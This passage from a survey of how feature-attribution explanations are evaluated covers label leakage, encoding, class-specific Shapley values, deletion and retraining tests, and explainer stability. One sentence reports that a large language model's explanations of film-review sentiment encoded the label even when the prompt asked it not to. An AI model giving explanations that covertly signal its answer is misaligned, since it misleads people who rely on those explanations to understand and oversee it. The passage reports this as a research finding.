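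REAL-X still fails even though its predictor can't learn a code from the masks, because its selector reads the whole input. The selector can pick values that happen to point to the right answer, such as "terrible" in a review where that word describes the reviewer's day. If the penalty is high enough, the selector can also leave out a control-flow feature, as it does with coin C.

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a leak-free method called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). It starts with every feature hidden and reveals features in steps, using only the values already revealed to choose what to reveal next. It never hides a revealed feature again, so the values still hidden at the end can't have affected the selection. On the toy review, SUWR could always check for "not" first and then decide whether to look at "great".

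The drawback of SUWR is that its choice in the first step can't depend on the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that when an explainer may show only one feature and every combination of values is possible, any leak-free selector must choose that feature independently of the input.

This makes the definition very strict. Suppose an explainer shows "not" when a review contains it and "great" otherwise. Among reviews with "great", the model outputs 0.2 if "not" is also present and 0.9 if it is absent. If half of these reviews contain "not", the word "great" alone implies an average output of 0.55. But a reader who knows the explainer's rule can infer from "great" that "not" is absent and the output is 0.9. The explainer therefore leaks, although many users would find its choices sensible. LIME leaks in the same way if a user keeps only its top word, because that word depends on the rest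 of the review. Asking how much an explanation leaks is therefore more useful than asking whether it leaks at all.

### Measuring encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding in almost the same way as label leakage. An explanation encodes if, once the values of the selected features are known, the label still depends on whether the selector chose those features. In one of their examples, an explainer shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. Neither value is related to pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis. Unlike the definition of feature leakage, this one excludes hidden information that is unrelated to the label.

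They also propose a measure of the amount of encoding, the average of

I(Eᵥ; y | xᵥ)

over the explanations that the method produces. I is mutual information, Eᵥ records whether the selector chose the set v, and xᵥ holds the values in that set. The average is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode.

Puli and colleagues used this definition to show that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't encode, because its values alone must predict the label as well as the whole input does. But a limit on the number of features may make that score unattainable. With three coins and a limit of one, showing only the relevant coin has a loss of 0.441 under EVAL-X, compared with 0.611 for always showing coin A and 0.693 for always showing C. EVAL-X therefore gives the best score of the three to the explanation that encodes how C landed. Hsia and colleagues had already shown that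 simple methods that encode the label can reach optimal EVAL-X scores on text.

Puli and colleagues developed another score, STRIPE-X, which ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. It therefore ranks "always show C" above "show the relevant coin", although C alone gives no information about the label. This makes STRIPE-X better suited to detecting encoding than to choosing the most useful explanation. Puli and colleagues used it to test a large language model's explanations of film-review sentiment, and found that the explanations were encoding even when the prompt asked the model to avoid it.

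### Explanations computed for one class

LIME and KernelSHAP have no selector that could pass the prediction to a predictor through its choice of features, but their explanations can still leak the label if a user computes each one for the true class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues proved that a few features chosen this way can appear to predict the label better than the whole input does.

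Suppose 20% of reviews like the toy review are positive, as the classifier predicts. The Shapley values for "positive" are 0.1 for "great" and −0.4 for "not", and for "negative" the signs are reversed. The word with the highest value for the true label is therefore "great" when the review is positive and "not" when it is negative. The classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.9 when it sees only "great", and "negative" a probability of 0.6 when it sees only "not". The average log loss is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the full review. One word appears to predict the label better than all three only because the choice of word depended on the true label.

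Jethani and colleagues looked for this effect in electrocardiograms, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. On all three datasets, the evaluation model predicted the true label better from the top features chosen by many of the seven class-specific methods they tested than from the full input. Flaws in the evaluation model could cause some of this improvement, but the improvement was smaller, if there was any, for methods that don't use the label.

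Computing the explanation for the predicted class removes this advantage, because the prediction depends only on the input. The explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely, as AIM's explanations may do. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed SHAP-KL, which computes Shapley values from a different value function:

v(S) = −KL(prediction from the full input ‖ prediction from S)

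With SHAP-KL, a feature gets credit for bringing the probabilities of all classes closer to the full prediction. On the toy review, "not" scores 0.73, "plot" 0 and "great" −0.54. The ordinary Shapley values for "negative" rank the words the same way, so a user who wants only the top word gets the same one from either method here.

The results on real data were also mixed. When the class-specific methods explained the predicted class, methods that consider all classes scored highest on electrocardiograms and retinal photographs. On discharge summaries, LIME scored slightly higher than SHAP-KL. Class-specific scores are still useful when the class is the same for every input, for example when a chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing.

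## Whether fidelity scores measure fidelity

Nobody can look up the true explanation of a neural network's prediction, so researchers judge explanations indirectly. Most tests keep or remove the features that an explanation identifies as important and measure how the network's output changes. These tests often disagree about which explainer is best, and an explanation can pass one of them without reflecting how the network reached its prediction.

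### Keeping features and removing them

Post-hoc accuracy checks only whether the black box gives the same label from the selected features, so it doesn't measure changes in confidence. In the toy review "great", "not", "plot", keeping only "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.8 to 0.6, but the explanation still gets a perfect score because the label is unchanged.

The change in log-odds measures the change in the model's confidence. Removing "not" from the toy review cuts the probability of "negative" from 0.8 to 0.1, a fall of 3.58 in log-odds. Removing "great" cuts it to 0.6, a fall of 0.98. But log-odds have no upper limit, so a few very confident predictions can dominate an average. For example, a fall from 99.9% to 99% counts about as much as a fall from 80% to 28%.

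A deletion curve plots the model's output as features are removed one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring feature. An explanation is considered good if the output falls steeply early on, which leaves a small area under the curve. Only the order of the features affects the curve, so an explanation that ranks the features correctly but gives them badly wrong scores does as well as a correct one.

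Tests that keep features can also disagree with tests that remove them, because the first kind measures whether a feature is enough for the output and the second measures whether the output needs it. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful", and one review contains both. Keeping "awful" alone preserves the label, so "awful" passes the post-hoc accuracy test. Removing "awful" also leaves the label unchanged, because "dreadful" is still there, so a removal test rates "awful" as unimportant.

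### Ten words for either label

AIM can explain any class, so Vo and colleagues used it to select ten words for class 0 and ten for class 1 for each IMDB review. They then gave the black box each list on its own. It predicted class 0 for 98.09% of the class 0 lists and class 1 for 98.96% of the class 1 lists, although the two lists for a review had almost no words in common. With LIME's lists, it predicted the intended class only about half the time.

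For at least 97% of the reviews, then, AIM found ten words that made the black box predict "positive" and ten others that made it predict "negative". Vo and colleagues present this as a strength, but it also exposes a weakness in post-hoc accuracy. If the black box classified the full review as "negative", the ten words for "positive" can't be the reason, yet they pass the same kind of test as the ten words for "negative". A set of words can therefore be sufficient for a label without having produced the original prediction.

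The same doubt applies to the words selected for the predicted label. A long review contains a vast number of ten-word sets, and many of them may lead the black box to predict "negative". An explainer that finds one of these sets has searched well, but the black box may have relied on other words when it classified the full text.

In one published example, a review calls a film slow and boring but praises its star's work elsewhere. AIM's words for "positive" include two that, in context, don't praise the film. "Superb" describes the star in a different film, and "realistic" comes from a complaint that other people had rated the film too highly.

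The best reply is that removing AIM's words for the predicted label also weakens the prediction. If those words were only one of many sufficient sets, the remaining sets should preserve the prediction without them. But masking them lowered the log-odds on IMDB by 7.53 on average, compared with 2.92 for L2X and 2.25 for LIME. A fall of 7.53 would reduce a confidence of 99% to about 5%. AIM also produced the largest falls on AG News and HateXplain. The words it selects for the other label are not necessarily a fault either, since a mixed review contains evidence for both labels and a good explainer should be able to find both.

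This reply makes it much more likely that the black box used at least some of AIM's ten words. The test removed all ten together, so it doesn't show that each one mattered. It also covers only the predicted label. A second useful test would remove the ten words for the other label from the full review. If those words had counted against the prediction, the black box's confidence in its original label should rise.

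Passing the test also means more when an arbitrary label is hard to produce. The table compares how often AIM's ten words produced the black box's original label with how often they produced a label fixed in advance.

| Dataset | Original label | Label fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (two classes) | 99.62% | 98.09% to 98.96% |
| HateXplain (two classes) | 92.98% | 87.76% to 88.59% |
| AG News (four classes) | 97.92% | 54.56% to 84.73% |

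On AG News, ten words often failed to produce a topic other than the one the black box had chosen, so AIM's score of 97.92% on that dataset is better evidence of fidelity than its higher score on IMDB.

### What the test puts in the gaps

Every test that removes features has to replace them with something, and the choice can change the result. In a table, zero may be a real value, so Vo and colleagues used either each feature's mean or random noise. They tested AIM on two tabular datasets, Admission (predicting whether a graduate application succeeds) and Adult (predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year). Each explainer could keep about half of the features.

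| Post-hoc accuracy | AIM | LIME | MAPLE | INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, mean | 94.00% | 93.00% | 94.00% | 91.00% |
| Admission, noise | 92.20% | 91.20% | 91.30% | 87.50% |
| Adult, mean | 99.00% | 86.63% | 91.72% | 81.93% |
| Adult, noise | 86.26% | 83.27% | 81.52% | 67.90% |

One test of fidelity keeps the features an explainer selects and replaces the rest with either their mean or noise. On Admission, AIM leads LIME by one point. On Adult, it leads by about twelve points with the mean and three with noise, and the change also swaps the ranks of LIME and MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to the training examples most relevant to the input. A test that removes the selected features gives yet another order. On Admission, MAPLE tied with AIM when its features were kept and the rest were replaced with the mean, but removing its features lowered the log-odds by only 0.74,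 the least of the four methods.

The black box for Adult was a logistic regression. Its coefficients give each feature's exact effect on the log-odds, so Vo and colleagues could have compared the explanations directly with those coefficients.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) recorded a much larger reversal in their paper *VARSHAP*. Their method, also called VARSHAP, scores a feature by how much fixing its value reduces the variance of the output near the input. They ranked eight versions of VARSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on three datasets, with three models for each. They ran each of three faithfulness tests twice, once replacing features with random values and once with a constant "black" value. The table gives average ranks for one version of KernelSHAP and one of LIME, where 1 is best and 8 is worst.

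| Test | KernelSHAP, random | KernelSHAP, black | LIME, random | LIME, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2.13 | 6.63 | 6.38 | 3.25 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 2.13 | 6.63 | 6.88 | 3.00 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 2.00 | 5.38 | 6.50 | 3.13 |

This version of KernelSHAP, which fills gaps with values from the data, ranked best of all eight on every test with random values but worst on two of the three tests with the black value. A second version, which fills gaps with zeros, did better with the black value than with random values. The reversal therefore probably depends partly on whether the explainer and the test remove features in similar ways. Gajewski and colleagues combine all the tests in one overall ranking, which hides the reversal.

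The replacement value also complicates AIM's results on images. Vo and colleagues compared AIM with KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one and so can't explain a black box. They kept 200 of the 784 pixels in each MNIST digit and set the rest to zero. The model then gave its original label for 99.10% of images with Integrated Gradients, 96.16% with AIM and 67.33% with KernelSHAP. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Integrated Gradients led with 200 and 300 pixels, but AIM led with 400.

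A pixel value of zero is black in these images, and about four fifths of MNIST's pixels are already black, so removing them changes nothing. A whole digit often fits within 200 pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so its highest-scoring pixels all lie on the digit. An explainer could get a high score on this test just by selecting the pixels that make up the digit.

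KernelSHAP's score stayed at 67.33% with 200, 300 and 400 pixels. Its pixel attributions may have been mostly noise, because estimating them for 784 separate pixels requires a great many masks.

### Retraining on masked data

When a test queries the black box on masked inputs, the output may change because the masked input is unlike the training data, not because an important feature is missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a four-step test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these two causes.

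1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the explainer's scores.
2. Replace a share of the top-ranked pixels, such as 10%, with a constant.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares.

If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones can't supply. The paper tested this on artificial data with a deliberately wrong ranking that put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

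ROAR takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs of each, which required training 120 networks. That was too many to train on the large ImageNet dataset, so the experiment used the small images of CIFAR-10.

Integrated Gradients, which came first on MNIST, does badly under ROAR. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that retrained models kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* also reports a poor result, and notes that Integrated Gradients satisfies formal axioms such as completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in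 output. The MNIST and ROAR results come from different images as well as different tests, so the change of test may not explain the whole contrast.

A low ROAR score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because ROAR removes features and then tests a retrained model rather than the original. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this point, describing ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose a model diagnoses X-rays from a hospital's stamp in the corner. A faithful explanation would point to the stamp, but once the stamp was removed, a retrained model could stay accurate by using the lungs, and the explanation would get a bad score. ROAR's developers acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

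ROAR also gives some explanations higher scores because of how they look. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* is consistent with this finding. InputIBA, the method that paper proposes, scored slightly below two methods that produce smooth maps. Smoothing InputIBA's maps brought its score about level with theirs, although smoothing adds no information about the model.

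A retrained model might also learn from which features were removed, much as L2X's predictor learns from which features were selected. EVAL-X reduces that risk by training one network on random masks, but its scores also come from a network other than the black box.

### A score that stayed flat

Some problems lie in the formula for the score. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on data about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features. They replaced the k highest-scoring features with their means and calculated

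F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

where f(x) is the model's output. For XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, the average score was about 0.62 for both explainers, whether the audit removed 3 features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues blame the model's extreme confidence and conclude that the score could no longer tell a good explanation from a bad one.

The flat score has another possible explanation. A very confident model gives outputs close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.62 could mean the output collapsed for 38% of the records and hardly changed for the rest. If removing three features has the same effect as removing 82, those three may have carried nearly all the information, which would be a success for both explainers. Removing three random features would help settle the question, but the audit didn't include that control.

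A more basic problem with the audit is that Ralinirina and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the top features matter, but the formula gives a high score when removing them changes little. The score is 0.25 if removing them cuts the output from 0.8 to 0.2, and 1 if the output doesn't change.

This affects the audit's ranking. For the neural network, the score after removing three features was 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP. Removing LIME's top three features changed the output by about 2%, and removing SHAP's changed it by about 16%, so SHAP had found the more influential features. But the audit's "Trust Score", which averages fidelity with stability, puts LIME ahead by 0.812 to 0.729. If larger changes in output raised the fidelity score instead of lowering it, SHAP would rank first.

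### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test explanations without removing features by generating data from a formula, so they know which features matter. Ellinson and colleagues did this with 11 random features and 10,000 training rows. The table shows the median percentage of relevant features that each method found across 20 runs.

| What the label depends on | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | SHAP | LIME | L2X |
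|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 19 | 30 |
| Sum of four squares | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 75 |
| Sum of four other effects | 99 | 91 | 82 | 92 | 96 | 43 |
| Product or squares, depending on a switch | 99 | 90 | 98 | 72 | 54 | 44 |

Ellinson and colleagues told SHAP, LIME and L2X how many features to name, while the other three methods chose the number themselves.

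On the product, LIME did no better than picking two of the 11 features at random, which would find 18% of the relevant ones on average. The effect of each factor depends on the sign of the other, so it averages out to zero over a wide neighbourhood and a linear fit misses it. In a sum of squares, each feature's effect is independent of the others, and LIME found all four features. LIME would rank among the best methods on a benchmark made only of sums and last on one made only of products.

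SHAP's 64% has a different cause. For a product of two independent features that average zero, exact Shapley values give each factor half the credit and every other feature none, so they would identify both factors if the model were perfect. But SHAP explained an imperfect model. Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and L2X learned directly from the labels, while SHAP and LIME each explained a separately trained model. SHAP explained an XGBoost model, using an algorithm specific to decision trees rather than KernelSHAP. If that model relied on irrelevant features, a faithful explanation would include them and score lower.

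A larger experiment supports this account. With 1,000,000 training rows, SHAP found 98% of the relevant features in the product, while LIME found 24%. More data probably improved the model that SHAP explained, but LIME's linear fit still couldn't capture the interaction. A known-answer test therefore measures fidelity to the data, and it measures fidelity to the model only if the model has learned the right formula.

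The first three rows also don't test whether an explanation suits the individual input, because in each, the same features matter for every input. An ordinary random forest, which ranks the features once for the whole dataset, found all the relevant features in those three cases and 67% of the relevant features in the case with the switch.

Irrelevant features can also change the results. Ellinson and colleagues added 89 of them to the product data and measured performance by F1, which combines the share of relevant features found with the share of named features that are relevant. Hide&Seek scored 90 out of 100, SHAP 14, and LIME and L2X 2 each. INVASE scored 0 when its penalty was chosen by predictive accuracy and 100 with the ideal penalty, which a user could identify only by already knowing which features were relevant.

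Independent random features lack the correlations often found in real data, so Ellinson and colleagues used the same kinds of formula to generate labels from the bills, payments and other details of 30,000 credit-card customers. They tested only the three strongest selector-predictor methods, again using F1.

| What the label depends on | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 99 | 100 | 86 |
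| Sum of four squares | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Sum of four other effects | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Three datasets with a switch | 71 to 81 | 57 to 74 | 52 to 66 |

INVASE was slightly better than Hide&Seek on the product and far better on the sum of squares, while Hide&Seek was better whenever there was a switch. On the sum of squares, Hide&Seek found only 67% of the relevant features, and 26% of its selections were wrong. Even so, it predicted the labels slightly better than INVASE did. One month's bill is a good guide to the next month's, so a predictor can be accurate even when it uses the wrong month. Accurate predictions from a set of features are therefore weak evidence that the explainer chose the right ones.

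When the correct attribution is unknown, researchers often judge explanations by their plausibility. Ellinson and colleagues note that Hide&Seek picked out the left-hand arcs that distinguish an 8 from a 3, and that its two top-ranked genes for breast cancer subtypes have established links to the disease. These results suggest that Hide&Seek finds useful patterns in data. They would be weak evidence of its fidelity to a given black box, which might rely on implausible features.

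### Comparing equally accurate models

Another approach checks whether the scores agree with how the model behaves, so it needs no known answer. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on California house prices and another 85 on wine quality. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best, leaving 16 for houses and 27 for wine. A group of models with nearly equal accuracy is called a Rashomon set. They then shifted features by a fixed amount and counted how often the results broke five expected relations.

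| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-scored feature affects the output more than the lowest-scored one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | almost no cases |
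| Features with scores near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations usually distinguished the most influential feature from the least influential, but the sizes of the scores were unreliable. The third row is the most troubling for anyone who compares models by their explanations, because when two models had different top features, their behaviour usually didn't differ accordingly. Such disagreements occurred in at most 12% of comparisons, though.

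LIME ranked the same feature highest for nearly every wine model and input. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether that feature dominates the prediction of wine quality or LIME fails to show differences between the models.

Some of these failures occur even when the scores are correct. For example, suppose the model is 3a + b, and an input has a at its average and b two units above its average. With random draws for missing features, the Shapley values are 0 for a and 2 for b. But shifting a by one unit changes the output by 3, while shifting b by one unit changes it by 1. The Shapley values are correct but break the first relation because they measure contribution relative to the average, not sensitivity to a small change. LIME's coefficients are closer to sensitivities, which may help explain its slightly better results.

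### Fidelity scores and human decisions

Even an imperfect fidelity score would be useful if it predicted which explanations help people. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with eight kinds of Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features. They trained networks to produce each kind of value, as FastSHAP does, and showed all the explanations in the same layout. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review, they judged whether the case was risky, stated their confidence and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

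No type of explanation reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions. The explanations that replaced missing features with zeros had the best average deletion score, but the odds that a participant would call them clear were 43% lower than average. The explanations rated clearest, which drew each missing feature separately from the data, had a worse deletion score. In an analysis of individual cases, none of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

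This shows that a good deletion score can't replace testing explanations on the people who will use them. Deletion scores may still measure fidelity, because a faithful explanation of a strange model may well be confusing, as LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was.

Some explanations made participants more confident without making them more accurate. Compared with no explanation, the odds of higher confidence rose by 58% when the scores used conditional draws and by 55% when they used counterfactual examples, which are altered cases that would get a different prediction. The networks learned these two kinds of scores least well. The network's top feature matched that of a high-sample KernelSHAP estimate 63% of the time for conditional draws and 53% for counterfactuals, compared with 90% for zeros. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between the eight kinds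 to their definitions, but errors in the learned scores may have contributed. Some participants may have gained confidence from explanations whose top feature was wrong by the explanations' own definition, but we can't tell from these averages.

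## Whether explanations stay the same when settings change

Researchers can test consistency without knowing the true explanation by changing something that shouldn't matter, explaining the same prediction again and comparing the results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that confidently refuses a loan. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the amount of credit, the applicant's existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account and credit history. An applicant who wanted to improve her chances would act differently depending on which explanation she received.

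### Which changes should matter

Knab and colleagues list several reasons LIME's explanations vary, including small changes to the input, the choice of masks, repeated runs and changes to the model. A user who sees two different explanations can't tell which of these caused the difference. A useful test therefore changes one of them at a time, and some changes should alter the explanation.

| What changes | Should the explanation stay the same? |
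|---|---|
| The random seed | Yes, because the black box and the input are the same |
| The explainer, retrained for the same black box | Yes, for the same reason |
| K | Users expect the top ten features to include the top five, but the best sets of each size may differ |
| The input, slightly | Only if the black box treats both inputs in the same way |
| The explanation method | Only if both methods estimate the same quantity |

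Variation in explanations counts against the explainer only when it comes from the explainer's own random seed. Retraining the black box may also change the explanations, but two equally accurate models may rely on different features, and their explanations should then differ. Hwang and colleagues separated the two sources of variation by using one seed to train the model and another for the explainer. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, changing the model's seed usually altered the explanations more. On two datasets with about 45,000 records, changing the explainer's seed had the larger effect.

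### L2X trained for 5, 10 and 20 words

L2X needs a value of K before training, so Vo and colleagues trained it separately for each of three values. The table shows its post-hoc accuracy next to AIM's.

| | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, L2X | 83.42% | 84.80% | 84.14% |
| IMDB, AIM | 99.02% | 99.62% | 99.88% |
| HateXplain, L2X | 70.17% | 75.32% | 82.90% |
| HateXplain, AIM | 85.15% | 92.98% | 95.22% |
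| AG News, L2X | 85.79% | 90.13% | 88.82% |
| AG News, AIM | 94.78% | 97.92% | 99.26% |

Longer explanations should generally preserve the prediction better, since the full text always preserves it. L2X followed this pattern only on HateXplain. On IMDB and AG News it did worse with 20 words than with 10, and both drops were larger than the reported variation between initializations.

The selected words also changed. For an enthusiastic review of the dance show *Riverdance*, the explainer trained for five words chose "loved", "favourite", "energetic", "brilliant" and "amazing". The one trained for ten words kept the first four but dropped "amazing", and its other choices included "obvious" and "butler", a dancer's surname. "Amazing" reappeared in the list of 20, in ninth place. For a lukewarm review of a horror film, only two of the five words were among the ten, which also included the padding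 used to bring short reviews up to a fixed length.

Even a perfect selector can drop a word as K grows. Suppose a classifier gives these outputs for a review made up of "slow", "not" and "great".

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "slow" | 0.3 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "great" | 0.9 |
| "slow" and "not" | 0.25 |
| "slow" and "great" | 0.6 |
| "not" and "great" | 0.1 |
| all three | 0.1 |

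The best single word is "slow", because its 0.3 is the closest to the full review's 0.1. The best pair is "not" and "great", which reproduces 0.1 exactly. A single ranking can't produce both selections, because if "slow" comes first, every longer list has to include it.

Trained selectors can also differ between runs because a long review contains many sets of ten words that predict the label about equally well, and which set a network learns to select depends on its random starting point. L2X's predictor adapts to whatever words its selector chooses, so nothing in training makes two runs select the same ones.

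The order of words within an L2X list is also less meaningful than it seems. L2X's K draws can land on the same word, so training encourages the selector to spread its probability over about K words, and the fifth and ninth words differ little in probability. It is therefore a more serious change when "amazing" drops out of the top ten than when it falls to ninth place.

Vo and colleagues attribute these changes to the choice of K, but they did not control for the effect of retraining the explainer for each K. Comparing the words selected by two L2X explainers trained with the same K but different seeds would show how much of the change came from retraining alone.

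AIM avoids the problem because it scores every word once and then sorts them. Its top five words are always the first five of its top ten, and the same is true of KernelSHAP and FastSHAP. This follows from the sorting, so it isn't evidence that the scores are right. The original LIME lacks this guarantee because it chooses K words first and then fits new weights to them.

### Repeating an additive explanation

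Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customers who leave a company. Their measure, k-stability, is the number of top-ranked features whose order a user can rely on.

1. Collect each feature's 50 scores and estimate a smooth distribution from them.
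2. Rank the features by average score, then measure the distance between the distributions of two features as 1 minus their shared area divided by their combined area. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
3. Find the largest k for which the top k features are all at least 0.9 apart.

If the two features' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If their errors are also independent, a single run would reverse the order of the two features about 3% of the time.

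The table compares LIME and SHAP on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It gives the share of inputs for which each method had the higher k-stability.

| Dataset | SHAP higher | LIME higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| Mobile phones | 84% | 4% | 12% |

SHAP's scores on the churn and diabetes data were practically identical in every run. Conti and colleagues attribute this to the large number of samples. A table with few features has few possible masks, and once an explainer has used them all, a new seed can't change which masks it uses. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) also found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP across repeated runs.

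These tests probably make SHAP look steadier than it is in practice. Conti and colleagues always filled in removed features from the same background data, while Hwang and colleagues drew 100 new background rows for each run. On a credit dataset with ten features, the most important feature differed between two runs on the same neural network in 43% of comparisons. Their limit of 1,024 masks covered every subset of ten features, so the change in background rows probably caused the differences. On two smaller datasets, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

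The choice of measure can hide this variation. When Hwang and colleagues calculated the ordinary distance between two lists of scores, almost no pair of runs exceeded their threshold for instability. For the same network, the top three features differed by more than the corresponding threshold in 49% of comparisons. Several features probably had similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them. For several models on this dataset, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones.

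### Retraining a learned explainer

Once trained, an explainer such as L2X or FastSHAP gives the same explanation every time it receives the same input. It therefore passes any test that only repeats the explanation, even if the explanation is inaccurate. Its explanations for that input vary only when it is retrained.

Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for text classifiers by running KernelSHAP with five seeds and training their learned explainer five times on the same data. The table gives the average correlation between the word rankings from two runs, where 1 means identical rankings.

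| Explainer | Yelp reviews | MNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Learned explainer, retrained | 0.76 | 0.77 |

With 200 masks, two KernelSHAP runs on a Yelp review shared only about one of their top five words. The learned explainer was at least as consistent as KernelSHAP with 8,000 masks, but it needed plenty of data. When each training run used a different 10% of the data, the correlation fell to 0.40 on Yelp and 0.45 on MNLI.

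Agreement between training runs can also come from shared mistakes. On MNLI, the rankings from two trained explainers correlated at 0.77 with each other but only 0.42 with the reference scores they had learned to predict. KernelSHAP with 8,000 masks was about as consistent, at 0.76, but correlated more closely with the reference, at 0.74. The learned explainers all used the same network design and training scores, so they could repeat the same errors. A bank whose two trained explainers agreed would still need to check them against a slower method.

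Vo and colleagues reported how much AIM's summary scores varied over five initializations, but not how many selected words stayed the same. The words seem to have changed on HateXplain, where stop words and punctuation made up 19.78% of AIM's ten selected words and that share varied by 2.54 points between initializations. L2X's share varied by only 0.14 points.

### Similar inputs

Vo and colleagues, who designed AIM, expected training across inputs to produce similar explanations for similar documents. They tested this with a measure adapted from *Learning to Explain: generating stable explanations fast* (Situ, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a different method from L2X despite its title. For each document, Vo and colleagues found 20 neighbours with the same predicted label, ten with similar words and ten with similar meanings as measured by the language model BERT. They removed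 stop words from the explanations, then divided the number of words that two explanations shared by the number of different words in the two combined.

| Overlap | AIM | L2X | LIME | VIBI | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.11% | 4.50% | 1.44% | 0.59% | 3.04% |
| HateXplain | 6.66% | 3.42% | 4.40% | 2.37% | 3.04% |
| AG News | 6.48% | 6.01% | 3.52% | 1.68% | 3.18% |

AIM scored highest on all three datasets, but all the scores were low. Two lists of ten different words score 5.3% if they share one word and 11.1% if they share two. On IMDB, AIM's explanations of two similar reviews therefore shared about one word, while LIME's shared one word in roughly every third or fourth pair. The actual number of shared words is lower still, because removing stop words left many lists with fewer than ten words.

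These results don't show that the explanations were wrong, because two reviewers can condemn a film in different words and an explainer can only select words that appear in the text. The experiment also had no comparison with randomly paired documents, so part of AIM's lead may come from favouring common words such as "worst", which appear in many negative reviews.

A faithful explanation sometimes has to change even when the input changes only slightly. In the toy classifier, adding "not" to the review "great plot" reverses the effect of "great". An explainer that gave "great" the same score in both reviews would be consistent but unfaithful to the classifier.

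*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* shows how noise can hide a real change in an explanation. The study grouped exact ages into bands while keeping the classifier fixed. For KernelSHAP, this is the same as explaining the original model on an input with a rounded age. The resulting change in the age score exceeded the variation between repeated runs in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. The rounding may have affected LIME just as much, because LIME's scores already varied so much between runs that a real change could go undetected. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of inputs, so an unchanged label didn't mean that the explanation had stayed the same.

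### When methods disagree

People who use several explanation methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the sizes of the scores weren't comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

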